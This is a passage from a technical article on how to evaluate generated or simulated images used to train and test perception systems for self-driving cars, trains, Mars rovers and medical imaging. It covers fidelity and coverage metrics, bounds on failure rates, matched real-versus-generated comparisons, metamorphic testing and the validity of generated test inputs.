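\text{recall} &= \text{share of real points inside at least one generated ball}\\
\text{density} &= \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \left(\text{number of real balls that contain } y_j\right)\\
\text{coverage} &= \text{share of real balls that contain at least one generated point}
\end{aligned}$$

Precision and density measure fidelity, while recall and coverage measure variety. Outliers can inflate precision and recall. In a one-feature example, the real values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the generated values are 10, 12 and 30, and $k=2$, so the ball around each point reaches its second-nearest neighbour in the same set. For the real point 20, that neighbour is 3, so its ball stretches from 3 to 37 and contains all three generated points. Precision is therefore 100%. The generated points are so scattered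 that their balls contain every real point, so recall is also 100%, although the two sets are very different. Density is 0.5, because each generated point lies in one real ball, whereas it would lie in about two if the sets matched well. Coverage is 20%, because four of the five real balls contain no generated points.

Even a perfect generator scores slightly below 100% on coverage. If the real and generated sets are equally large, each neighbour of a real point is as likely to be generated as real. The point's ball contains no generated points only if its $k$ nearest neighbours are all real, which has a probability of about $1/2^k$. With $k=5$, a perfect generator scores about 97%.

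Rare conditions barely affect any of these averages. Fog accounts for 130 of the 43,023 clear, snowy and foggy training images in BDD, so a generator that never produced fog would lose at most 0.3 percentage points of coverage. The team has to calculate coverage separately for each condition in the operational design domain, and it cannot measure coverage of a condition that its real data lack. Measuring variety is also worthwhile for training data. In *Evaluating Validity of Synthetic Data in Perception Tasks for Autonomous Vehicles*, Talwar, Guruswamy and colleagues (2020) trained three detectors on images from two conventional simulators with different graphics quality, and found that diversity in the training set mattered much more than visual fidelity.

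None of the measures so far takes labels into account, so moving every pedestrian's box ten metres to the left would leave the scores unchanged. A generator that returned its own training images would also score almost perfectly on these measures, even though its output would add no evidence.

### The network behind the measures

The meaning of a distance in feature space depends on the network that computes the features. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested this with 41 generators trained on four datasets: small photographs of objects, ImageNet, faces and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at one image at a time and judged whether it was real or generated, giving 207,000 answers. Stein and colleagues used the share of wrong answers as the measure of realism and compared it with 17 automatic measures.

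None of the measures in common use correlated strongly with the participants' judgements. Diffusion models were the most realistic on three of the datasets and tied with GANs on faces, but GANs often had the better FID. Greater variety in the GANs' output did not explain this. Inception-V3 was one cause. Heatmaps showed that the image regions influencing FID were typically outside the face in images of faces, and covered a single object in images of bedrooms. FID, a version of it corrected for sample size, and the kernel distance ranked the generators in nearly the same order when they used the same network, so changing the network matters more than changing the distance formula.

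Stein and colleagues recommend replacing Inception-V3 with DINOv2, a network trained on a large image collection without labels. This change brought the rankings into line with human judgement. A team that still uses FID should follow this advice, though the experiments included no street scenes or medical scans. Other researchers have proposed measures for particular kinds of image. For example, *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays* (Tam and Engelhardt, 2025) proposes the Embedded Characteristic Score. Copying remains a problem whichever network is used. Stein and colleagues found that some generators had memorised training images, particularly in the dataset of small photographs, and that no existing test for memorisation could distinguish it from an ordinary poor fit or a loss of variety.

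Agreement with human judges is also the wrong goal for a safety test, because people cannot see the faint ripple that a detector can learn to use as a shortcut. DINOv2 may also respond to the ripple differently from the vehicle's detector.

### The limit of any general measure

Suppose that a perfect general measure existed. The strongest general statement about two distributions is a bound on their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event:

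$$\mathrm{TV} = \sup_A \left|p_{\text{real}}(A) - p_{\text{gen}}(A)\right| = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \left|p_{\text{real}}(x) - p_{\text{gen}}(x)\right|dx$$

The two expressions agree because the difference is largest when $A$ contains exactly the inputs that are more probable in reality than in the generated data. Both distributions sum to 1, so the surplus on those inputs equals the shortfall on the rest, and each is half the total absolute difference.

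Let $F$ be the set of inputs, each taken with its correct label, on which the perception system fails. $F$ is an event like any other, so

$$\left|p_{\text{real}}(F) - p_{\text{gen}}(F)\right| \le \mathrm{TV}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p_{\text{real}}(F) \le p_{\text{gen}}(F) + \mathrm{TV}$$

If the distance between the generated and real data is 0.01 and the system never fails on generated data, its failure rate on real data can still be as high as 1 in 100. A requirement of no more than 1 failure in 10,000 is a hundred times stricter, so the result cannot establish whether the system meets it.

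An ordinary case of mode collapse can reach the bound. The earlier generator that omitted only snow, which appears in 1% of real images, has a total variation distance of 0.01 from the real data. If the detector fails on every snow image and no others, its failure rate is 1% on real images and zero on generated ones, a difference equal to the bound. FID cannot provide this bound because it can be zero even when the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. This happened in the earlier single-feature example, where the two distributions had no value in common.

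Showing that the distance is below 0.0001 is not feasible either. A team could train a classifier to separate real from generated images, using equal numbers of each. If $A$ is the set of images that the classifier labels as real, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{real}}(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - p_{\text{gen}}(A)\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

At a distance of 0.0001, even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.005% of the time when telling real images from generated ones. Measuring a classifier's accuracy to within 0.005 percentage points at 95% confidence would take about 384 million held-out images, half of them real. Even then, low accuracy would prove little, because a better classifier might separate the two sets. Testing the detector directly on 30,000 independent real images with no failures would support the 1-in-10,000 requirement at the same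 confidence. A team with enough real images to validate the generator with a classifier would not need generated images for that test.

The team can avoid this limit by measuring only how far $p_{\text{real}}(F)$ and $p_{\text{gen}}(F)$ differ for the system in the safety case. Total variation covers every possible event, but the safety case depends only on that system's failures.

### Comparing the system's results on matched items

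To test whether generated data can replace real training data, researchers train one system on each and test both on real data. Ravuri and Vinyals did this for ImageNet. For medical images, *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies, 119 of which used GANs. Training on synthetic images alone lowered the Dice coefficient, which measures how well a segmented region overlaps the correct one, by a median of 10.2%. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised it by a median of 1.2%. The synthetic images were more useful as a supplement than as a replacement, though the reviewers judged only 60 of the 160 studies to have a low risk of bias.

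For test data, the best comparison uses matched pairs, in which a real image and a generated one show the same scene. Suppose a team has 1,000 such pairs, each with one pedestrian, and runs the same detector on both images:

| | Detector misses the generated pedestrian | Detector finds the generated pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses the real pedestrian | 10 | 40 (false confidence) |
| Detector finds the real pedestrian | 40 (false alarm) | 910 |

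The detector's miss rate is 5% on both the real and generated images, but only 10 of the 50 real misses also occur on the matching generated images. Equal averages may be enough if the team wants to estimate the overall miss rate. But if it wants to find and fix the situations in which the detector fails, the generated images would not reveal the other 40 real misses, and 40 of the 50 misses they did produce would not occur on the matching real images. Methods that estimate a failure rate by combining a few real results with many generated ones are also more precise when the results within individual pairs agree.

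To show that synthetic data can replace real data, a study has to show that any difference in performance is acceptably small. *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images* compares real and synthetic brain scans by using each to outline and grade tumours. To compare grading performance, the researchers drew 10,000 random resamples of the patients and treated a difference as significant if its 95% interval excluded zero. Resampling whole patients is right, since images of one patient are not independent. However, an interval that includes zero does not establish that synthetic scans can replace real ones. If the interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −4 to +2 points, for example, the synthetic scans might be four points worse. Evidence for substitution would require setting a tolerance in advance, say two points, and showing that the whole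 interval lies within two points of zero.

Matched comparison requires real images of the conditions that the generator is supposed to supply. A team with 200 matched pairs of dry-night images learns little about how its generator performs in fog. The result also applies only to the detector tested, so the team has to repeat the comparison when the detector changes.

### Fidelity that depends on safety

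Some disagreements in a matched pair don't matter. If a slow-moving car's detector finds a pedestrian 200 metres away in the real image but not in the generated one, the difference has no effect on safety at that moment. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) built this idea into a definition of fidelity in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*. "Instance-level" means that the definition applies to one generated item at a time.

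Let $s$ be a description of a scenario, such as "one near car, one distant car, rain", and $\mathrm{RW}(s)$ the set of all real images that fit it. Cheng and colleagues defined four kinds of fidelity for a generated image $\tilde{x}$ of the scenario. Each requires that at least one real image $x$ in $\mathrm{RW}(s)$ match it in some respect:

- Input-value fidelity requires nearly the same pixel values.
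- Latent-feature fidelity requires nearly the same values in chosen internal layers of the perception network.
- Output-value fidelity requires nearly the same output from the network.
- Safety-aware fidelity requires the same result for the objects that matter to safety, such as the near car, and ignores the rest.

Even if a generated image closely matches a real one pixel by pixel, a neural network may give different outputs for the two, because a tiny change to an image can alter its answer. The outputs are guaranteed to match closely only if the pixel difference is smaller than the network's local robustness radius, the distance within which no change to that image can alter the output appreciably. Under safety-aware fidelity, outputs can match even when both are wrong. If the detector misses the near car in both the real and generated images, the generated image has worked as a test.

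The definition is weaker than it sounds because it requires only that "at least one real image" have the same safety result as each generated image. Suppose the detector misses the near car in 1% of the real images of a scenario. If the generator produces only images in which the detector finds the car, every one of them satisfies the definition, because real images with that result exist. The definition therefore limits false alarms but offers little protection against false confidence. A team that needs that protection should add the reverse condition, that for every real image in $\mathrm{RW}(s)$ the generator can produce one with the same safety result. The two conditions correspond to precision and recall, with safety results in place of image features.

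Cheng and colleagues compared each generated image with its real counterpart and counted the safety-relevant objects that a detector found in one but missed in the other. They used object size as a rough substitute for a proper analysis of which objects matter. Their 90 real images came from KITTI, a set of recorded drives. They used style transfer to give these images the look of the CARLA driving simulator, and ControlNet, an addition to diffusion models, to redraw them from edge maps or depth maps.

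No single fidelity score for a generator holds for every perception system, because the same generated images suit some detectors better than others. With the detector FCOS, the images generated from edges gave at least 216 inconsistent results and the CARLA-style images at least 105. With SSD300, the figures were 107 and 105.

Calibration means adjusting the generated images to reduce these inconsistencies. Cheng and colleagues tried 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness to find the one with the fewest inconsistencies. On the CARLA-style images, SSD300 had 130 inconsistencies with the worst combination and 105 with the best. The best combination varied between detectors and often wasn't the one that gave the closest match in raw outputs. These gains are probably optimistic, because Cheng and colleagues chose and scored the settings on the same 90 images. A team using the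 method should score the chosen setting on new pairs. It should also count false confidence and false alarms separately, because calibration could lower the total by removing false alarms while false confidence grows.

Pairing depends on control over the generator. Cheng and colleagues used DALL-E 3, a text-to-image model, to draw scenes from written descriptions, but they could not precisely control how many vehicles appeared or where. They therefore had to compare the share of near objects missed instead of comparing individual objects.

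### Which image measures track driving behaviour

Image measures would still be useful if they could predict how a driving system behaves, since they take less work than matched tests on every new generator. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) examined whether they can in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, using pix2pix and CycleGAN to make simulated images look real. For vehicle detection, they used 1,064 KITTI images, each paired with a computer-rendered copy of the same scene. For lane keeping, in which a single network turns the image into a steering command, they used images from a small physical car on an indoor track and from its simulator.

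Lambertenghi and Stocco calculated 13 measures. Three of them, FID, KID and the Inception Score, apply to whole sets of images. The Inception Score rates how confidently Inception-V3 classifies the generated images and how varied its classifications are. The other ten measures compare single images by pixel error, structural similarity, texture, colour distribution or network features. One of these, the semantic segmentation score, compares the labels a segmentation network assigns to the generated image with those of the source, as in the original pix2pix experiments. Lambertenghi and Stocco then tested how well each measure correlated with the driving network's prediction error, its confidence and the image regions that influenced its output.

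The existing measures did not consistently track the networks' behaviour, and each GAN's performance varied between the two tasks. A pixel measure can mislead partly because it can give a lower error for a missing pedestrian than for a slight change in brightness. For example, erasing a distant pedestrian of 10 by 25 pixels from a 1,242 by 375 image, by changing each of those pixels by 100 grey levels, gives a mean squared error of 5.4, while brightening the whole image by three grey levels gives an error of 9.

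Lambertenghi and Stocco then fine-tuned the measures based on network features for each driving task. The tuned measures correlated with the networks' behaviour more robustly than the other measures did, for both GANs and both tasks. A tuned measure is therefore a reasonable way to choose between generators before a more demanding test. That test is still needed, because a measure can correlate strongly with behaviour across many images and still fail on the pairs in which a pedestrian disappears. The experiments also scored predictions on individual images, whereas in a moving car each steering command changes the next image, so small errors can build up.

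### A smaller gap and the same verdict

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated or generated observation or behaviour and its real counterpart. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure this gap or try to reduce it. Perception was the most common focus, and 84 studies addressed it alone. Of the 179 studies that tried to reduce the gap, 12 used GANs and 14 used diffusion models.

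Of the 235 studies, 94% include some form of validation or measurement, but only 61 (26%) report measures from more than one of four families: correspondence of sensor data or perception, behaviour of the driving system, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. A study that measures only image similarity cannot show whether the car brakes at the same point. Even the 61 may not link their measures, since a study can report both image similarity and braking distance without testing whether one affects the other.

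Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that reducing the discrepancy between simulated and physical tests does not by itself establish that they have the same outcome. Suppose a car must stop at least 1.0 metre from a pedestrian, and in reality it stops at 0.9 metres and fails. In the original simulation it stops at 1.4 metres, and after image translation at 1.1. Translation has cut the error from 0.5 to 0.2 metres, but the simulated car still passes. Now suppose the real distance is 1.1 metres and the simulated one is 1.4, so both cars pass. If translation reduces the simulated distance to 0.9 metres, the error shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 metres, but the simulated car now fails while the real one passes.

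Differences between simulated and real images can also cancel out. A simulator might draw pedestrians with too much contrast, which lowers a detector's miss rate by three points, and road surfaces with too much clutter, which raises it by three. The detector's overall miss rate would then match its rate on real images. A GAN that corrected only the road surfaces would make the images more realistic but leave the miss rate three points too low.

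The direct way to check generated tests is to repeat a sample of them on a real vehicle and count how often the results agree. The sample should include tests that the system passed, because repeating only the failures can reveal false alarms but will miss cases where the system passes the generated test and fails the real one. Replaying recorded images is a useful check on perception, but it cannot fully replace driving because the recorded view does not change when the car steers or brakes.

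Badano, Graff and colleagues at the FDA (2018) made a comparison at this level in medical imaging. In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, they ran a clinical trial entirely by computer simulation, without a GAN. They imaged 2,986 virtual patients with both ordinary mammography and tomosynthesis, which builds up a three-dimensional picture of the breast. Lesions were easier to detect with tomosynthesis for every breast size and lesion type, and tomosynthesis had also performed better in a trial with human patients and radiologists. This match supports the simulation, but it is limited evidence, because a simulation biased towards tomosynthesis would have produced the same result. A stronger check would include a comparison in which the human trial found no advantage.

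*Building trust in AI-generated health data* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) describes a statistical tool that researchers at Virginia Tech and three other universities designed to judge whether synthetic data could replace patient data in a clinical trial. They published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Yulia Gel, one of the developers, says the aim is to reach the conclusions that a trial with real people would reach. The team tested the tool by comparing synthetic mammograms with real patient data in a study of different radiation doses. It is now discussing with the FDA how to adapt the tool for evaluating devices before and after they go on sale.

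The tool combines statistics with computational topology, which describes shapes by features such as separate pieces and holes. In an image, software can gradually raise a brightness threshold and record the level at which each bright region or hole appears and disappears. Large structures usually persist over more levels than noise does. *The Density of Cross-Persistence Diagrams and Its Applications* (2026) describes a related technique for comparing real and generated data directly. It can detect structural differences that traditional measures often miss, but it requires a lot of computation.

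Topology may well capture the branching structure of breast tissue better than Inception features do, but it is still a general description of the images, so similar topology does not guarantee similar trial results. A small, faint lesion might add only one short-lived region to the topological record, yet determine whether a radiologist recalls the patient. Before relying on a topological comparison, an assessor should measure how often synthetic data passes it when that data would have changed a trial's conclusion. This requires trials in which the answer from real patients is already known.

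## Testing a perception system with generated inputs

To use a generated image as a test, testers need to know what the perception system should report for it. Software engineers call the source of the right answer an oracle, and the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. A generator can produce thousands of images in an afternoon, far more than people can label by hand, so test designers use one of three other methods. They keep the label of the source image, generate the image from an existing object map, or require the system's output to stay the same after a change that should not affect it.

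### Keeping the source image's label

The TACTIC test method changes the weather in labelled street photographs but keeps their label maps. It uses MUNIT, a GAN that separates an image's content from its style, and searches each kind of weather for the version on which the tested network does worst.

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, ran TACTIC on 220 images from Cityscapes, a set of labelled street scenes from 50 European cities. The network under test was DeepLabV3, a segmentation network. They scored it by the overlap between the car pixels it reported and those on the label map:

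$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{car}} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the car pixels the network found, $FP$ the pixels it wrongly labelled as car, and $FN$ the car pixels it missed. If the map has 1,000 car pixels and the network finds 900 of them but also wrongly labels 100 other pixels as car, the overlap is 900/1,100, or 0.82.

The median overlap was 0.90 on TACTIC's night images and 0.80 on its sunny and snowy-night images, but 0.10 on rain and daytime snow. The rain and daytime snow images were unrealistic and showed no recognisable cars, though the label maps still listed them. Even a network that finds every car in real rain would fail this test, so the failure is a false alarm, which an engineer could not tell from the scores alone.

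### Drawing the scene from a known map

Attaoui and colleagues' own method, DESIGNATE, generates each test image from a map of its correct labels. The AirSim driving simulator places a virtual car on a street and outputs a map of what the car's camera would see, with each pixel marked as road, car, building and so on. The generator of pix2pixHD, a high-resolution successor to pix2pix, is trained on Cityscapes and turns the map into a realistic image of a European street. The network under test then labels the image, and software compares its labels with the map.

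A genetic algorithm sets the virtual car's position and orientation. It starts with 12 candidates, keeps those that give low car overlap or unfamiliar scenes, and combines and alters them over 100 generations. An archive stores the worst result for each distinct kind of scene, so the output is a varied set of failures.

Over ten runs, the median car overlap was 0.77 on DESIGNATE's images and 0.85 on images from random positions. In at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's images, the network found no car pixels. Because the search was designed to find failures, these results do not estimate how often the network would fail on a road.

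A search for low scores also favours images in which the generator has left out a car, because the network scores badly on those too. DESIGNATE therefore discards an image if the network's overlap on it is more than 0.1 below its overlap on the plain simulator image of the same scene. The filter removes many false alarms, but it would also remove a real failure that occurs only on the realistic image, for instance one caused by a texture the simulator lacks. For any archived image with zero overlap, the network must therefore have scored at most 0.1 on the simulator image as well.

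Retraining provides better evidence that the failures mattered. Attaoui and colleagues retrained the network with DESIGNATE's images added to the training set, and its median overlap on 500 real validation images rose from 0.82 to 0.90. Training for longer on the original data raised it only to 0.84.

They repeated the work with a network that labels rocks, sand and bedrock for a Mars rover. The search reached its lowest scores without a GAN, with a median overlap, averaged over classes, of 0.32 on raw simulator images and 0.49 on GAN images. However, retraining on the raw images lowered the network's average score on real Mars photographs from 0.49 to 0.47, while retraining on the GAN images raised it to 0.53. Many of the extra failures on raw images were probably false alarms caused by the crude simulator.

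The generator can also make a test too easy. Another search method, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of similar scenes where the network gets only one right. Most of the failures it found on simulator images involved distant cars only a few pixels in size. When Attaoui and colleagues added the GAN to DeepJanus, the median overlap rose from 0.74 to 0.87, probably because the distant cars vanished from the images. The generator's training images contained no cars that small.

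The oracle may not detect such a loss. If a near car covers 20,000 pixels and a distant one 100, erasing the distant car lowers the overlap only to 0.995. The network passes without being tested on the distant car, which gives false confidence if it would miss that car on a real road. Attaoui and colleagues regard such distant cars as irrelevant to driving, which is reasonable in a city. At 130 km/h, though, a car needs about 130 metres to stop, assuming one second of reaction time and firm braking, so whether a distant car matters depends on the operational design domain.

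### Editing real track scenes by condition

A map can also come from a real photograph that people have labelled. In *Towards Scenario-based Safety Validation for Autonomous Trains with Deep Generative Models*, Decker, Bhattarai and Lebacher (2023) at Siemens used maps from RailSem19, a set of 8,500 labelled views from the front of trains and trams. They trained a segmentation network on 7,140 of the images and kept 1,360 for testing. They also trained pix2pixHD with an encoder, an extra network that summarises the appearance of each labelled region in a short list of numbers. They grouped these lists into ten clusters per class, which gave them typical skies for cloud, sun and night. To turn a scene into night, they replaced the numbers for its sky and generated the image again from the same map. For snow, they also had to change the numbers for the vegetation, ground, track and trackbed.

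This produced cloudy, sunny, night and snow versions of the test set. The network still found the tracks well in all of them, but at night its scores dropped sharply for people, cars and other vehicles on the rails. These are the objects a driverless train most needs to detect, but the generator also drew them badly. Decker and colleagues saw significant artefacts in scenes with buildings, people and cars.

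To separate the effect of darkness from that of unrealistic rendering, the researchers gradually changed the light in single scenes. In one, the overlap for a vehicle on the line ahead went from 0.89 to 0.90 and then to 0 as the light moved towards night. But the vehicle had also begun to look unnatural, so either darkness or poor rendering could have caused the failure. In a more informative scene, the overlap for the rails fell from 0.95 on the original image to 0.01 on a synthetic sunny version that looked almost the same, because the network mistook the railway for a tramway. The overlap recovered to 0.91 further towards night. The rails hardly changed in appearance, so the network's classification of them was unstable regardless of the light.

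Gradual editing is worth copying because it lets a reviewer see at what point in the edit the failure begins and whether the object is still recognisable there.

### Requiring a consistent answer

When an input has no label, a tester can instead use a rule about how the output should respond to a change in the input, an approach called metamorphic testing. For a program that computes sines, one rule is $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$, which a tester can check without knowing the correct value of either side. For a car, the rule might be that the steering angle should stay about the same in rain, because rain does not change the shape of the road.

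Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, were the first to combine this idea with a GAN. They trained an unpaired translation model, UNIT, on highway video recorded in sunshine and on 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube. The model then translated the sunny frames, and they counted how often a steering network $S$ changed its answer by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$:

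$$N(\epsilon) = \sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|S(x_i) - S(\tau(x_i))| > \epsilon\,\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a sunny frame, $\tau(x_i)$ is its translated version, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The tests covered three publicly available networks. With rain and a tolerance of 10°, the counts were 5,279 for Autumn, 710 for Chauffeur and 656 for Rwightman. With a tolerance of 40°, Autumn's count was still 5,279, while Chauffeur's fell to 71 and Rwightman's to 0.

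Every inconsistent answer from Autumn in rain was therefore off by more than 40°, which looks more like a breakdown than a weakness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn suffers because, unlike Chauffeur, it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible cause is flicker in the generated images. Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent motion between successive frames, and a generator that translates each frame separately can make textures flicker in a way that real rain does not. Zhang and colleagues judged the generated images only by eye and did not test the networks on real rain, so the counts don't show which explanation is right. *DeepRoad* established that the method could find many inconsistencies, but not how many of them were faults.

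How much does an inconsistency prove? If the correct angle $c$ is the same for both frames, then

$$|S(x) - S(\tau(x))| \le |S(x) - c| + |S(\tau(x)) - c|$$

If the correct steering angle is the same for the original and altered images, two answers that differ by more than 10° mean that at least one is wrong by more than 5°. Agreement does not limit the error in this way, because a network that steers 20° too far left in both sunshine and rain passes the test. The assumption that the correct angle stays the same can also fail if altering the image makes an object truly invisible.

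Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, used consistency to guide a search because leading space simulators, such as PANGU, render planets in detail but cannot output a map of rocks and sand. They expect this problem to become more common as testers turn to diffusion and language models, which produce scenes without exact labels.

The method, ORBIT, keeps DESIGNATE's search but replaces its score, the overlap between the network's output and the true map, with a substitute. The most successful substitute was a mirror test. The network labels an image and its mirror image, software flips the first output, and the search minimises the overlap between the two outputs. Attaoui and Pastore first had to train the network further on a half-mirrored dataset so that mirroring alone would not cause errors. The other substitutes compared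 the outputs before and after adding noise, measured how far the network's internal activations were from those on training images, or measured how much its output varied when random neurons were switched off.

Attaoui and Pastore needed the ground truth to check whether the substitutes lead to real errors. In their first experiments, they therefore used their own Mars simulator, which does output maps, and generated the images from those maps with pix2pixHD. The search did not use the true score.

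| Score that guided the search | Median true overlap on the images found |
|---|---|
| Mirror test | 0.44 |
| Noise test | 0.48 |
| Unusual activations | 0.50 |
| True map (DESIGNATE) | 0.50 |
| Variation with neurons off | 0.63 |
| None (random positions) | 0.64 |

A lower figure means worse errors, so the mirror test did at least as well as the true map. The variation test hardly beat chance, probably because an uncertain network can still be right, whereas at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong.

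They then switched to CycleGAN, which translates the simulator's picture directly and needs no map. They trained it on 15,453 simulator images and 16,064 real ones. They could no longer measure true overlap, because CycleGAN's output is not guaranteed to match the simulator's map. The mirror score was nearly unchanged, at 0.47 compared with 0.48. Retraining on the images raised the network's median overlap on real photographs from 0.44 to 0.51, compared with 0.53 for DESIGNATE. These results are indirect but useful evidence that the method works without labels.

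Attaoui and Pastore themselves point out a limitation of this test. The search may turn the rover so that a small rock comes into view, but the GAN may fail to draw the rock. The image and its mirror image then both show plain sand, so the network's two answers agree and it passes without being tested on the rock.

### How many reported failures are real

A valid input for a safety test has a correct label and could occur in the operational design domain. Studies of test generators usually split this into two questions. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the domain, and ask separately whether that label is still the original one. If a generator changes a digit 5 into a clear 6, the image is valid by their definition, but a classifier that labels it 6 is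 correct.

Riccio and Tonella ran five generators against classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday photographs, and collected only images that the classifier appeared to misclassify. Two of 220 paid assessors then judged each image. For Feature Perturbations, a tool that alters the inner layers of a GAN's generator, 81% of the house-number images were recognisable as digits, and 46% of those kept their original label, so only about 37% of the reported failures were genuine. Across all five tools, an average of 38% of the recognisable house numbers kept their label. The two assessors agreed on whether a house-number image was recognisable in only about three quarters of cases, and Riccio and Tonella excluded the rest.

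The researchers also tested whether software could do this checking, using two automatic validators based on autoencoders trained on the classifier's own data. The validators reject any image that they reconstruct badly. They matched human judgement 78% of the time. On everyday photographs they accepted every image, including four from the BigGAN generator that both assessors had rejected as showing no real object. On house numbers they rejected nearly all the black-and-white digits from one tool, although people recognised 61% of them. Neither validator checks the label, and both can reject unusual but valid inputs, as filters for generated training images do.

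Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared GANs with diffusion models and variational autoencoders under one search procedure. It starts from a generator input whose image the classifier gets right, then alters that input to reduce the gap between the classifier's confidence in the expected class and in the next most likely one. A negative gap counts as a failure. With 364 assessors, they obtained these results at the larger of two step sizes:

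| Task | GAN: failures | Recognisable | Label kept | Diffusion: failures | Recognisable | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96 | 67 | 42 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 83 | 30 | 15 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs | 69 | 22 | 5 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 85 | 71 | 23 | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 99 | 86 | 44 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Assessors confirmed 129 of the 432 failures found with GANs (30%) and 162 of the 429 found with diffusion models (38%). Some of the unconfirmed failures may also be genuine, since images on which the assessors disagreed do not count as recognisable here. The diffusion models did better than the GANs on photographs and worse on digits. They also had an advantage, because Maryam and colleagues adapted a large pretrained model, while the GANs for digits and small photographs were trained only on the classifier's training set.

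The low rates are partly due to the search itself, because the surest way to reduce a classifier's confidence that an image shows a 5 is to change the image so that it shows something else. A tester who counts failures without looking at the images will count these changes as successes for the search.

One remedy is to keep the generator close to its typical output. In StyleGAN2, an intermediate code $w$ determines the image, and truncation moves it towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

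$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 < \psi < 1$$

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how truncation affects test inputs. People judged 25 images for each setting. For handwritten digits, 11 of 25 were valid without truncation and 20 of 25 at $\psi = 0.6$, but diversity, the average perceptual distance between valid images, fell from 0.194 to 0.152. For small colour photographs, the number of valid images rose from 13 to 17 of 25 and diversity fell from 0.424 to 0.383. An adaptive version, which lowers $\psi$ step by step until a starting image is acceptable, gave 15 valid digits of 25 with a diversity of 0.252, the highest of any setting on that dataset.

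These are small samples of small images, but the direction of the effect matters for safety. If one coordinate of the code followed a normal distribution, 4.6% of images would lie more than two standard deviations from the average without truncation, compared with about 0.09% at $\psi = 0.6$. If rare street scenes correspond to such extreme codes, truncation removes false alarms by removing the scenes that might have revealed a fault. A team can reasonably use truncation when looking for failures, but should not then be reassured by finding none.

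### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

When a perception system fails on a generated image, a reviewer can inspect the image, correct the label if necessary, and find or stage a similar real scene to see whether the system fails there too. Passing 10,000 generated images cannot be checked in the same way. If the generator never produces distant cars or small rocks, the test does not cover them, and the results do not reveal the omission.

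This argument depends on people checking the reported failures, but the time this takes is not a serious obstacle. Two reviewers who each spend a minute per image can check 500 reported failures in about 17 hours of combined work. If 30% are genuine, they will find about 150. Attaoui and Pastore suggest grouping the images by similarity and inspecting about five from each group, which takes even less time.

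A more serious objection is that an image can look perfect to a reviewer and still contain a faint artefact that caused the failure. Only a real scene can settle this, and some scenes cannot be staged. An operator could park a vehicle on a closed line at night to repeat the Siemens test, but nobody can send a child running across a motorway in snow. When the scene cannot be staged, the cautious course is to treat the failure as real until other evidence explains it.

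After dismissing two out of three failures because the images were poorly generated, reviewers may also dismiss a genuine failure for the same reason. In the rail study, the vehicle's unnatural appearance was a good reason to doubt the result, but not enough to discard it. Reviewers should write down a reason for each dismissal, and a second person should review a sample of the dismissals.

Passing generated tests is also useful evidence when generated images have been compared with real ones. Suppose a team matches each of 300 independent real scenes with a generated version and finds that the system never passes the generated image but fails the real one. At 95% confidence, this mismatch then occurs in at most about 1% of scenes. If the system goes on to pass every generated test drawn from the same conditions, its real failure rate in those conditions is also at most about 1%. Passing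 more generated images does not lower this limit, because it comes from the number of real scenes, and the limit does not apply to conditions that the pairs left out.

### Keeping the generator and the test data apart

All of this assumes that the test is independent of what the system has already learned, but a generator can break that independence without anyone noticing.

As with training data, the generator must not learn from the reserved test images, but here there is a further reason. A generator that has learned from these images will redraw them better than new scenes, so a check for artefacts will look too favourable. Decker and colleagues say they trained their generator on RailSem19, but not whether they left out the 1,360 test images. An assessor should ask before relying on the results.

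Test images can also leak into the detector's training set even if no generator was trained on them. In an experiment by Attaoui and colleagues, all the TACTIC images were altered copies of 220 of the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They retrained the network on up to 900 of these copies and then scored it on the same 500 images. The leak could only favour TACTIC, the rival method, and its median gain was still just 0.02. The leak therefore does not undermine their conclusion, but the same overlap would invalidate a score used in a safety case.

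**One generator should not supply both the training set and the test set.** If a generator surrounds every night pedestrian with a faint halo, a detector can learn to rely on the halo, and a test set from the same generator will not expose the problem because its pedestrians have the halo too. A second generator helps only if it does not share the fault, and two models of the same design trained on the same recordings may well share it. Real test images avoid this problem, so the retraining results on real street and Mars photographs are more convincing than any score on generated images.

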